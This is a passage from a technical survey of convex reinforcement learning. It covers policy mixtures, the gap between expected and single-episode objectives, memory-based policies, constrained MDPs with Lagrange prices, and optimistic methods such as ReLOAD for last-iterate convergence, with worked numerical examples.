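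Even a perfect solution may fail to learn about the environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with a starting state and two end states, 0 and 1, which the agent can never leave. The action RANDOM leads to either end state with probability ½. The action TEST always leads to the same end state, but which one depends on which of two possible worlds the agent is in. The agent does not know which world it is in, and taking TEST would reveal it.

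With γ = 0.9, the starting state has a share of 0.1. TEST puts the remaining 0.9 on one end state, for an entropy of 0.47 bits, while RANDOM splits it evenly between two, for 1.37 bits. The policy with the highest entropy therefore always chooses RANDOM and learns nothing about the world. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in EVE, which they consider unsuited to "noisy TV" problems, where a source of randomness attracts the agent without teaching it anything.

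The example allows only one attempt, but Hazan and colleagues' algorithm can restart the environment any number of times. Its planner tries every action in the starting state many times before treating that state as known, so it would learn during training what TEST does, even though the policy it returns would hardly ever choose TEST.

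## What a mixture of policies does in one episode and over many

Nearly every algorithm described so far returns a weighted list of policies instead of a single one, because the planner's best responses are usually corners of K and the minimiser of f often lies between them. In the corridor, the planner finds only "always left" and "always right", so the algorithm has to keep both to produce the even split.

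### Averaging visits and averaging actions

If the agent draws policy i with probability αᵢ at the start of each episode, the mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average Σ αᵢdᵢ, as *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) notes. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) proves this for two policies by conditioning on the draw. With probability ρ the agent visits each state-action pair as often as policy 1 does, and otherwise as often as policy 2 does. Although the spread between runs does not average in this way, *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) points out that every expected value does, such as the expected cost of a run.

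Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives a single policy, but this can go wrong, as the six-state example of Hazan and colleagues shows. An agent moves up or down twice. The first move takes it to an upper or a lower state, and the second to a top, middle or bottom cell. It reaches the middle cell by going up and then down, or down and then up. The goal is to end in each cell equally often.

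| Policy | Up at the start | Up from the upper state | Up from the lower state | Top, middle, bottom | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Policy 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Average of action probabilities | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 1.082 |
| Average weighted by visits | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |

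Policy 2 is the mirror image of policy 1. Both solve the problem, and so does drawing one of them at random. Averaging their action probabilities with equal weights doesn't solve it, because policy 1 reaches the upper state twice as often as policy 2, so its choice there should count twice as much. With those weights, the chance of going up from the upper state is (2 · 1/2 + 1 · 1)/3 = 2/3, as in the last row.

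The loss of entropy is small here, but it can be much larger in longer tasks. In Double Chain, an agent that draws one of the two policies "always left" and "always right" reaches an end of the chain in most episodes, while an agent that averages their actions moves at random and hardly ever reaches an end.

### Converting the mixture to one policy

Written out for a mixture, the division rule for recovering a policy from its visits is

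π(a | s) = Σ αᵢdᵢ(s)πᵢ(a | s) / Σ αᵢdᵢ(s),

where dᵢ(s) is policy i's share of visits to state s. The weight of policy i in state s is the probability that the agent is following policy i, given that it is in s. In the tabular case, where one can list every state and action, a mixture is therefore never strictly necessary. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, state the result for discounted visits, for long-run averages and for episodes of fixed length.

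Outside the discounted case, the single policy that matches a mixture may have to depend on the time step. Suppose an agent starts in A and can stay there or leave for B, from which it can never return. An equal mixture of "stay" and "leave" spends half of its long-run time in each place on average. No stationary policy does this, because an agent with any fixed, nonzero chance of leaving eventually leaves and spends none of its long-run time in A. A policy that leaves with probability ½ at the first step, and never afterwards, matches the mixture.

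The conversion can fail if the total number of visits is infinite. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives an example with one state and two actions. The agent picks an action with equal probability at the first step and then takes action 1 forever, so the expected number of times it takes action 2 is 0.5. A policy with fixed action probabilities can't match this, because it takes action 2 either never or infinitely often. Discounting removes the problem by making the totals finite.

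*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves the same positive result for very general state spaces, including continuous ones. The right single policy therefore still exists with neural networks, but it is hard to find because the formula requires every policy's relative share of visits at every state the agent might reach. For a robot like Ant, even a rough density estimate for one policy is hard to get.

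Supervised learning avoids the density estimates. One can run the mixture for many episodes, record the states and actions, and train a new network to predict the action from the state. With a flexible enough network and unlimited data, weighted by the discount, the predictions converge to the converted policy. In practice the network makes small errors, which lead to states where it had little training data and makes larger errors. It must also represent the mixture's distribution over actions. If half of the policies steer left around an obstacle and the other half steer right, a network that outputs the average steering angle will drive into the obstacle.

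Keeping the mixture means storing every policy. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) trains several policies side by side and returns those from every round, so ten policies and fifty rounds make 500 networks. That is manageable, but storing one network for each of the 24 million rounds in Hazan and colleagues' theorem for 100 states would take up 96 terabytes, assuming a million parameters per network and four bytes per parameter.

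Most of the policies in a long mixture are redundant. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture needs at most S(A − 1) + 1 policies in a table of S states and A actions, or 301 for 100 states and four actions. The same theorem reduced the mixture to n + 1 policies in apprenticeship learning. Choosing which policies to keep requires each one's occupancy measure, so with neural networks we again face the problem of estimating densities.

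### The finite-trial objection

Every guarantee so far concerns f(d), where d contains expected visit shares. An actual episode has its own shares, the empirical occupancy measure d̂, and d is the average of d̂ over infinitely many episodes. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody runs a policy infinitely often. A trader deploys a strategy once, and a robot trained in simulation may have to perform well in its first real episode. They argue that the quantity to minimise is then the average of f(d̂), not f of the average. By Jensen's inequality, which holds for every convex f,

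f(E[d̂]) ≤ E[f(d̂)],

so the usual objective is too optimistic. If f is linear, the two sides are equal, which is why the distinction does not arise in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, A and B, at each of ten steps. The goal is to divide its time evenly between them. The table compares three ways of doing this.

| Behaviour | Entropy of the expected shares | Average entropy of one episode |
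|---|---|---|
| Draw "stay in A" or "stay in B" | 0.693 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.693 | 0.640 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0.693 | 0.693 |

All three get a perfect score under the usual objective. But the mixture never visits more than one room in an episode. Converting it to a single policy doesn't help, because that policy chooses a room by coin toss at the entrance and then stays there.

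Mutti and colleagues bound how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong objective. Suppose that f changes by at most L times the summed absolute change in the visit shares, and that performance is measured over n pooled episodes of T steps each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that is best for expected visits loses at most

4LT · √(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

compared with the policy that is best for n episodes. The loss shrinks like 1/√n, but the constants are so large that the bound says nothing about small n. With three states, six steps and δ = 0.1, it takes about 4,700 episodes to fall below 2L, which is the most that f can vary in any case.

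A simpler argument gives a much smaller bound. The loss is at most 2L times the expected distance between the empirical and expected shares. Over n episodes, the standard deviation of state s's share is at most √(d(s)/n), and the sum of these deviations over all S states is at most √(S/n). The loss is therefore at most 2L√(S/n). With three states, this bound is informative from the fourth episode on. Neither bound applies to entropy unless it is smoothed.

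For a single episode, the evidence has to come from examples. Mutti and colleagues computed the best policy for each objective in three tiny environments and ran each policy 1,000 times:

- In an exploration task with three states and six steps, the single-episode policy visited all states equally often in every run.
- In an imitation task with twelve steps, it matched the expert's shares of 1/3 and 2/3 exactly in every run.
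- In a five-step investment task, the goal was a high average reward in the worst 40% of outcomes. The single-episode policy adjusted its choices to the results so far and did significantly better than the other policy.

In all three tasks, the policy that was best for expected visits could have a poor run. Mutti and colleagues chose these environments to be as simple as possible, so the results show that the loss can be significant, but not how large it typically is.

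The paper also lists reward maximisation under linear limits as a case where the two objectives agree. This holds if the limit applies to the average over episodes. If an agent may spend at most 30% of its time in a room, a mixture that spends all its time there in three episodes out of ten, and none in the other seven, meets the limit on average but far exceeds it in those three.

### How the gap depends on the number of episodes

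According to Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Cyrus Derman pointed out the difference between the two objectives in 1970, though without giving examples or measuring it. They prove a lower bound on the gap for a fixed policy. If f is c-strongly convex, then over n episodes

E[f(d̂)] − f(d) ≥ (c/2n) · Σ Var[d̂(s, a)],

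where the variance is between single episodes. For the squared distance to an expert, c = 2 and the two sides are equal. Suppose the expert spends 70% of its time in A and 30% in B, and the apprentice stays in A with probability 0.7 and in B otherwise. The expected shares match perfectly. The variance of each share is 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21, so the average squared distance is 0.42 after one episode and 0.01 after 42.

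Santos and colleagues also prove an upper bound that shrinks like 1/√n, but it limits how far a single batch of episodes can deviate. For the average over batches, smoothness gives an upper bound of the same form as the lower bound, with the smoothness constant in place of c. The gap therefore shrinks like 1/n when the function is both smooth and strongly convex.

Mutti and colleagues had suggested that the difference disappears if episodes never end. Santos and colleagues show that this is true only in some cases. With discounting, the early steps carry most of the weight even in an endless episode. For γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, so chance events in those steps never average out. With long-run averages, the difference disappears for stationary policies if the environment is unichain, meaning that under every deterministic policy there is only one set of states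 in which the agent can end up for good. If there are several such sets, the agent ends up in one of them on each run and stays there however long the run lasts.

Santos and colleagues simulated three small environments and found that the gap remained for every γ below 1. As γ approached 1, the gap disappeared in two of the three. In the third, the agent could get stuck in either of two states. Adding a little noise to the transitions allowed the agent to escape, and the gap then disappeared there as well.

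Their result for unichain environments covers stationary policies but not mixtures. The corridor is unichain, yet an agent that draws "always left" and keeps to it never visits Right, even in an endless run. Its long-run shares are ½ for Middle and ½ for Left, with an entropy of 0.693. The converted policy, which tosses a coin each time it is in Middle, has shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ and an entropy of 1.040 in a single endless run. With γ = 0.9 the advantage is smaller, but Left's share still varies clearly less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.077 for the converted policy and 0.237 for the mixture. Conversion can therefore improve single runs even though it leaves the expected visits unchanged.

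### Policies that remember where they have been

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli illustrate the value of memory with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. The best stationary policy picks a room at random, explores it, returns to the middle and picks again at random. It explores the same room twice in half of the episodes. (The paper assigns equal probability to the three outcomes of left twice, right twice and one of each, but two independent, equally likely choices give them probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½.) An agent that remembers which room it explored first goes to the other one.

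For a single episode of fixed length, some deterministic policy that depends on the history always maximizes the expected entropy of the agent's state visits. The proof treats the whole history as the state and gives the agent a reward only at the end, equal to the entropy of its visits. This makes the problem an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. A policy without memory has to compromise between histories that call for different actions by choosing at random. Each time it picks the wrong action, it loses at least the difference between the best and second-best achievable entropy.

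Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy with memory to the best stationary policy in two tests with three states, over 100 runs each. In the first, a simplified version of the two rooms that lasted nine steps, the policy with memory found the best path every time. The second was River Swim, a short chain whose far end is hard to reach, and it lasted ten steps. Both policies reached the far end equally well, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other states.

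The two-room example doesn't require memory. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the best episode is a fixed sequence of actions, so a policy with a clock but no memory can carry it out, in this case by visiting the left room first and then the right. Memory gives a further advantage only if chance affects where the agent goes. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that in some environments the best policy with a clock beats every stationary policy, and the best policy with memory beats every policy with only a clock.

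### Why single episodes are hard to plan

Treating histories as states makes the problem very large. With three states and 20 steps, there are up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, full-length histories. Mutti and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for the general problem exists unless P = NP.

Santos and colleagues have a shorter proof based on the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. The agent goes through the numbers one at a time and decides whether to include each, and f is the squared difference between its sum and the target. A policy can achieve an expected f of zero in a single run only if some subset hits the target exactly. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 7, no subset does, and the lowest possible squared error in a single run is 1. The usual objective, which applies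 f to expected visits, is trivial to optimise here because errors in different episodes cancel out. If the agent includes each number with probability 7/16, the expected sum is exactly 7 and f is zero.

Santos and colleagues show, however, that the agent doesn't need its full history, because the current state and a running total of discounted visits to each state-action pair are enough. They leave open whether their results carry over to the undiscounted case. In that case, plain visit counts are enough, because f depends only on the final counts and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Storing counts instead of histories also saves a lot of space, since twenty visits to three states can produce only 231 sets of counts. The number still grows rapidly with the number of states, so the problem remains hard in general.

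Mutti, De Santi and Restelli suggest several less demanding forms of memory. A policy could depend only on the last few states, which is enough in their simplified two-room task but not in River Swim. It could also keep a record of its visits that gives older ones less weight, or use a recurrent neural network to summarise the history. They also suggest tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current history and picks the best next action, so the agent never has to compute a complete policy.

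Santos and colleagues implemented tree search with 4,000 simulations per step. They cut episodes off after H steps, which introduces an error of at most 8Lγᴴ, or about 0.0002L for γ = 0.9 and H = 100. The table shows the average cost of a single episode over ten runs; lower is better. In the last row's task, the agent's cost is the highest of three possible costs.

| Task and environment | Random actions | Best policy for expected visits | Tree search |
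|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Entropy, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Highest of three costs, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

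Tree search did better in every task except Taxi imitation, where it tied. In the larger entropy tasks, the policy for expected visits was barely better than acting at random. The comparison doesn't include a policy that uses the time step but not the past, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from remembering the past. Tree search also needs a simulator of the environment, and Santos and colleagues warn that the table of running visits may become too large when there are many states and actions.

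### When expected visits are the right target

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, write that most applications need good performance over a handful of episodes, or even one. That is plausible for trading or medical treatment, but many uses of convex MDPs pool data across episodes. In maximum-entropy exploration, for example, no single episode has to cover everything as long as all the episodes together do. More recently, *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses Frank-Wolfe to choose expected visits that make data as informative as possible, and the main term of its information measure is proportional to the amount of data.

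Pooling episodes also removes the need to draw policies at random. An agent that alternates between "stay in A" and "stay in B" has visited both rooms equally after two episodes, and a fleet of robots can send half its members to each room. In general, giving each policy its exact share of the episodes removes the variance caused by the draw, but not the variance within each policy's runs. In a large population of agents, the expected shares are visible at a single moment. Mutti and colleagues cite work that treats convex reinforcement learning as a special case of mean-field games, which model such populations.

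Apprenticeship learning can justify using expected visits even for a single episode. Abbeel and Ng match feature expectations only to ensure a similar expected reward. Because that reward is linear, there is no Jensen gap, and the guarantee on expected reward holds even if no single episode resembles the expert's behaviour. The objection still applies if the goal is to resemble the expert, or if the harm from a bad episode outweighs the benefit of a good one.

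## Convex constraints and the price attached to each one

Many tasks require an agent to collect reward while staying within limits. For example, a wireless network controller should maximise throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target, and a robot should run fast without putting too much torque on its joints. When the reward and the limits are all linear in d, the task is a constrained MDP. Its best policy often has to choose actions at random, in which case no fixed reward makes it the only optimal policy. In the game, the reward player enforces each limit by attaching a price to it, a penalty that lowers the agent's reward.

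### From a limit to a price

Take a reward r and one limit, c · d ≤ b. To fit this into the general game, let f(d) be −r · d if d respects the limit and infinite if it does not. The conjugate f∗(λ) is then finite only if λ has the form −r + μc for some number μ ≥ 0, and for such a λ it equals μb. The reward player therefore has only μ left to choose, and the payment is

g(d, μ) = −r · d + μ(c · d − b).

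This is the Lagrangian of the problem, and μ is a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as a price because the policy player receives the reward r − μc, so it loses μ for every unit of c. If there are several limits, each has its own price.

The payment is linear in μ with slope c · d − b, so a gradient step for the reward player is

μₖ₊₁ = max(0, μₖ + η(c · dₖ − b)).

The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

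The smallest case has one state and two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives 0, and the agent may choose action 1 at most 40% of the time. Subtracting the constraint's price μ from action 1's reward leaves 1 − μ, while action 2 still gives 0. The best response is therefore action 1 if μ is below 1 and action 2 if μ is above 1. The actions tie at μ = 1.

With η = 0.3 and a starting price of 0, the policy player chooses action 1 for six rounds, while the price climbs to 1.08. From then on, the price cycles through 1.08, 0.96, 1.14, 1.02 and 0.90, and the best responses are actions 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Action 1 comes up in two rounds out of five, which is exactly 40%. This is no accident. Every round adds η(pₖ − 0.4) to the price, so summing over N rounds gives

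(average share of action 1) − 0.4 = (μ_{N+1} − μ₁)/(ηN).

The price stays between 0 and 1.18, so the right side shrinks like 1/N. The effect of the first six rounds fades slowly, and the share is still 0.434 after 106 rounds.

The regret bound for mirror descent requires a bounded set of choices, but in other problems the price might grow without limit. The usual safeguard is Slater's condition, which requires some policy d′ to meet the limit with slack ζ > 0, so that c · d′ ≤ b − ζ. Under the optimal price μ∗, d′ cannot do better than the solution d∗, so r · d′ + μ∗ζ ≤ r · d∗, and μ∗ is at most (r · d∗ − r · d′)/ζ. In the example, "always action 2" has a slack of 0.4 and earns 0.4 less than the solution, so the bound is μ∗ ≤ 1, which matches the exact value of μ∗. If the slack is tiny, the bound is large and the problem may be hard to solve.

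The designer can then cap the price at some M above μ∗. The theorem for the general game bounds the error by the sum of the two regrets, R_π + R_λ. With the cap, this bound also implies that the average play exceeds the constraint's limit by at most (R_π + R_λ)/(M − μ∗).

### Limits that are convex but not linear

Suppose now that f is any convex objective and that the agent must satisfy hᵢ(d) ≤ 0 for several convex functions hᵢ. Zahavy and colleagues apply the Fenchel identity to the objective and to every constraint, which turns the Lagrangian f(d) + Σ μᵢhᵢ(d) into the largest value of

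ν · d − f∗(ν) + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ · d − hᵢ∗(vᵢ))

over the vectors ν and vᵢ. The reward player would choose these vectors together with the prices. But the product μᵢvᵢ is not concave in μᵢ and vᵢ jointly, so the minimax theorem and the regret bounds do not apply. The remedy is a change of variables. With ζᵢ = μᵢvᵢ, the payment becomes

ν · d − f∗(ν) + Σ (ζᵢ · d − μᵢhᵢ∗(ζᵢ/μᵢ)).

The last term contains the perspective of hᵢ∗. The perspective of a convex function φ is μφ(ζ/μ), which is jointly convex in ζ and μ for μ > 0. The payoff is therefore concave in all the reward player's variables and linear in d. The policy player faces the single cost vector ν + Σζᵢ and can use the same algorithms as before.

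In the two-action case, we can also write the 40% limit as p² − 0.16 ≤ 0. The conjugate of h(p) = p² − 0.16 is v²/4 + 0.16, and its perspective is ζ²/(4μ) + 0.16μ. The optimal price μ is 1.25 instead of 1 because this form of the constraint has a different slope at p = 0.4. But the penalty for each use of action 1 is still ζ = 2μp = 2 · 1.25 · 0.4 = 1, so the two actions tie as before.

Follow the Leader is awkward here because there may be no best price in hindsight. If the average play so far breaks a limit, a higher price would always have earned the reward player more. If the average play is strictly within the limit, the best price is zero. Capping the price at M ensures that a best price exists, but the price then jumps between 0 and M. Zahavy and colleagues suggest running mirror descent on all the variables at once. They also mention a three-player game in which one player chooses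 ν and the ζᵢ, for example by Follow the Leader, and another sets the prices. They do not analyse that game's regret.

### An entropy floor in Deep Sea

Zahavy and colleagues tested a convex constraint in Deep Sea, a standard exploration problem in which only one exact sequence of actions leads to the single positive reward. The agent had to maximise this reward while keeping the entropy of its occupancy measure above a constant C, which they set to half the maximum possible. The constraint function is C minus the entropy, so the reward becomes

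r(s, a) − μ(log d(s, a) + 1).

The price thus sets the weight of a bonus for rarely visited pairs, like the one in maximum-entropy exploration.

The policy player was Impala, a deep reinforcement-learning agent that learns from many copies of the environment in parallel, and the reward player used Follow the Leader. Impala did very badly without the entropy constraint, but adding it made Impala perform about as well as bootstrapped DQN, which trains an ensemble of value networks to track uncertainty. Zahavy and colleagues found this surprising because Impala does not track uncertainty, and they suggest the constraint as a reasonable heuristic for hard exploration problems. Like their other experiments, this was an untuned proof of concept.

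The entropy floor is easy to meet. Deep Sea is an N by N grid in which the agent drops one row at every step, so even a fixed path spreads its visits evenly over N rows and has an entropy of log N. If the maximum entropy counts every cell and both actions, the floor is half of that, ½ log(2N²), which is only about 0.35 nats more than the fixed path's entropy. Acting at random exceeds the floor but finds the reward only about once in 2ᴺ episodes. The constraint alone therefore doesn't force the agent to find the reward, and the benefit must have come from how the bonus changed during training. The paper does not report how the price changed or how Follow the Leader set it.

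### Steering towards a target set

Sometimes the designer has a list of requirements and no particular reward to maximise. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) addresses this case. The agent observes a vector of measurements z at every step, such as whether it has just hit a rock. The long-term measurement z̄ of a policy is the expected discounted sum of these vectors, and the goal is to find a mixture of policies whose z̄ lies in a convex target set C. The paper's algorithm, ApproPO, minimises the distance from z̄ to C, so it gets as close as possible if the requirements cannot all be met.

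They first assume that C is a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its points. Its polar cone consists of all vectors λ with λ · x ≤ 0 for every x in C, and

distance from z̄ to C = the largest value of λ · z̄ over all λ in the polar cone with ‖λ‖ ≤ 1.

If the only measurement is the excess over a limit, C is the set of numbers x ≤ 0 and λ is a price between 0 and 1. If C contains only the zero vector, λ can be any vector of length at most 1. In this second case, setting z = φ − μ_E (scaled by 1 − γ) gives the game from apprenticeship learning.

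ApproPO repeats three steps for T rounds:

1. A reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a policy for the reward −λ · z.
2. The agent runs this policy several times to estimate its long-term measurement ẑ.
3. The reward player adds ηẑ to λ and projects the result back onto the permitted set.

Projecting a vector requires only a way to find the point in C closest to it. Subtracting that point from the vector gives the vector's projection onto the polar cone. If this projection is longer than 1, dividing it by its length brings it into the unit ball.

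Let B be the largest length of a measurement, ε₀ the error of the reinforcement-learning algorithm and ε₁ the error of the estimates. The distance of the final mixture from C exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, long-term measurements can reach 100, and reducing the first term to about 1 takes 10,000 rounds. More rounds do not reduce the other two terms. For a target set that is not a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues append a constant to every measurement and use the cone through the extended set. This multiplies the error by 1 + δ, and a smaller δ requires a larger constant and therefore more rounds.

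If the designer only wants to satisfy the requirements, the algorithm can use any policy with a reward of at least zero under the current λ, instead of a best response. When some mixture lies in C, such a policy exists for every permitted λ. If none exists for some permitted λ, the requirements are incompatible. Miryoosefi and colleagues also cache all past policies and their measurements, so the algorithm can skip a round of training when a cached policy is good enough for the new λ. To maximise a reward as well, they suggest a binary search over the required reward level, using the same cache throughout.

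The ApproPO experiments used a small grid world in which a Mars rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and 5% of its actions go wrong at random. They compared ApproPO with RCPO, a 2019 method that adjusts a price for each limit while a policy-gradient algorithm learns. Both had to keep the discounted probability of hitting a rock to at most 0.2. RCPO maximised the reward, while ApproPO only had to reach a reward of −0.17, slightly less than RCPO's final reward. In 25 runs, both met the safety limit and reached similar rewards after about 8,000 steps.

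ApproPO could also keep its visits within a distance of 0.12 from an even spread over one half of the grid, a requirement that RCPO cannot express. Adding this requirement raised the number of entries in λ from 2 to 66 without noticeably slowing learning. The comparison shows that ApproPO can match RCPO once it has a suitable reward target. That target came from RCPO's result, so the experiment does not test how well ApproPO finds the best reward on its own.

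### Why the latest policy keeps swinging

These guarantees all apply to a mixture or an average. In practice, people usually deploy the final policy, which in the two-action case always chooses the same action. Always choosing action 1 breaks the limit, and always choosing action 2 earns no reward. Drawing one of the logged policies at random meets the limit only on average over many runs.

Best responses are not the only cause. Suppose the policy player instead changes p gradually, by a gradient step. The payment in the two-action case is −p + μ(p − 0.4), which equals

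(p − 0.4)(μ − 1) − 0.4.

With x = p − 0.4 and y = μ − 1, each player's gradient depends only on the other's variable:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηyₖ and yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηxₖ.

Squaring and adding shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every round, so the players spiral away from the saddle point at any step size. With η = 0.1, starting from p = 0.5 and μ = 1, the distance from the saddle point grows from 0.10 to 0.16 in 100 rounds. After about 280 rounds, the swings are so large that p hits zero.

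*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the same game, xy, to explain why constrained reinforcement learning oscillates. They write that the average still converges, but this requires bounded choices or a step size that shrinks with the number of rounds. With no bounds and a fixed step, the average eventually diverges too.

Oscillations also appeared in a simulated walker that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in single runs the agent switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The average hid this because different runs were at different points of the cycle.

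### Optimistic gradients

ReLOAD replaces each player's latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one. This is the latest gradient plus its most recent change, a simple forecast of the next one. In the two-action case the updates become

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η(2yₖ − yₖ₋₁) and yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η(2xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

The correction bends the path towards the saddle point. With the same start and step size as before, the distance to it falls from 0.10 to 0.06 after 100 rounds and to 0.0006 after 1,000.

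Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player is not always enough, so correcting only the price and leaving the reinforcement-learning algorithm unchanged may fail. In the game xy, for example, the players keep circling if only one is optimistic. A best-response policy player would not work either, because it returns a corner of K in almost every round, no matter how well the price converges.

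If both players use optimistic mirror descent on occupancy measures and prices, the last iterate converges to a saddle point for any step size below ½. This limit assumes suitably scaled constraints. In the more general theorem, it is 1/(2L), where L bounds how fast the gradients change. Convergence is consistent with the lemma that no fixed reward is enough. The reward converges, and in the two-action case it converges to zero for both actions. The policy converges to p = 0.4 because of the path the players took, while an agent trained from scratch on the final reward could end up with any p.

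The theorem gives no convergence rate for constrained MDPs. Moskovitz and colleagues prove a fast rate only under a curvature condition, which a Lagrangian that is linear in both players' choices does not meet. The guarantee also does not cover neural networks, because the problem is then no longer convex. With neural networks, the method has to keep a copy of the previous value network to compute both gradients from the same sampled experience.

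The experiments also support the idea in settings the theorem doesn't cover. In a game where a paddle catches falling balls, the agent was allowed only a limited time on the left side of the screen. Without optimism, it alternated between lingering on the left and ignoring the balls that fell there. With ReLOAD, it learned to wait on the right until the last moment, then catch the ball. In the walker task with a height limit, the ReLOAD agent learned to walk on its knees.

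Moskovitz and colleagues then compared ReLOAD with other methods on five simulated control tasks, with limits on height, speed or torque and eight training runs per method. They scored each method by its reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit, and ReLOAD had the highest average score on every task. It also beat agents trained with a fixed price, estimated by averaging the final prices of earlier runs. They chose these tasks because standard agents oscillate on them, so the results show that optimism helps with oscillation but not how often it occurs. They also tested ReLOAD on an existing benchmark, where they found that the limits were so extreme that oscillation was not a threat. ReLOAD did at least as well as the baselines on nearly all of the benchmark's tasks and better on the hardest ones.

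### Last-iterate guarantees since 2025

A second way to stop the swings is to make the best response itself stochastic. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus of τ times the entropy of the agent's actions. In the two-action case, the best response is then

p = 1/(1 + e^((μ − 1)/τ)),

which changes smoothly with the price. With τ = 0.1, a price of 1.04 gives p = 0.4 as the only optimum, so the policy can be computed from the price alone.

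The bonus generally biases the solution, and the bias shrinks as τ gets smaller. But a small τ makes the policy very sensitive to the price. An error of 0.01 in the price changes p by about 0.02 when τ = 0.1 and by more than 0.2 when τ = 0.01.

Lu and colleagues solve each regularised problem almost exactly before changing the prices, and add a small quadratic penalty on the prices. Their algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, apart from logarithms, to come within ε of both the best reward and the limits. A simpler version updates the policy once per price change and needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ evaluations, or 1/ε^3.5 if it starts from an accurate solution for the initial prices. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, these are 10⁴, 10¹⁰ and 10⁷ evaluations respectively. The algorithm computes the policy to deploy from the final prices.

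These results require Slater's condition, but not the coverage assumption used in many earlier results. Under that assumption, the agent must have some chance of starting in every state, which fails even in the corridor because the agent always starts in Middle. The rates count exact gradient evaluations, so they give little indication of how many episodes an agent needs. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies the harder case where the agent has to explore and estimate its policy's value while it learns.

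Earlier guarantees often had other restrictions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists two algorithms, RPG-PD and OPG-PD, that converge in the last iterate but allow only one constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies optimism to training language models on human feedback under safety constraints. It also gives an example in which the standard method may fail to converge even though the policy's objective is strongly concave.

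Other work adds curvature through a penalty. In the two-action case, replacing the limit with a penalty of ½β(p − 0.4)² for exceeding it gives the optimum p = 0.4 + 1/β. With β = 100, the agent chooses action 1 in 41% of rounds, slightly above the 40% limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses quadratic penalties for maximum-entropy exploration under constraints. According to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, this method guarantees the quality of the last policy with on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples if the policy's parameters and occupancy measure meet certain regularity conditions.

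An augmented Lagrangian combines a penalty with a price, which removes the bias. In the two-action case, the reward and the price cancel at μ = 1, leaving only the penalty, which is smallest at exactly 0.4. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) takes this approach. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the method requires on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations and relies on the coverage assumption, but it allows several constraints.

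## Mirror descent and policy gradient: updating one policy

Most of the methods for unconstrained goals produce a list of policies, because the policy player switches from one best response to the next. The policy player can instead keep a single stochastic policy and change it a little in each round, as the mirror descent and policy gradient families of algorithms do. Mirror descent came to convex MDPs from the theory of games with very large populations, and policy gradient comes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

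### A population instead of an opponent

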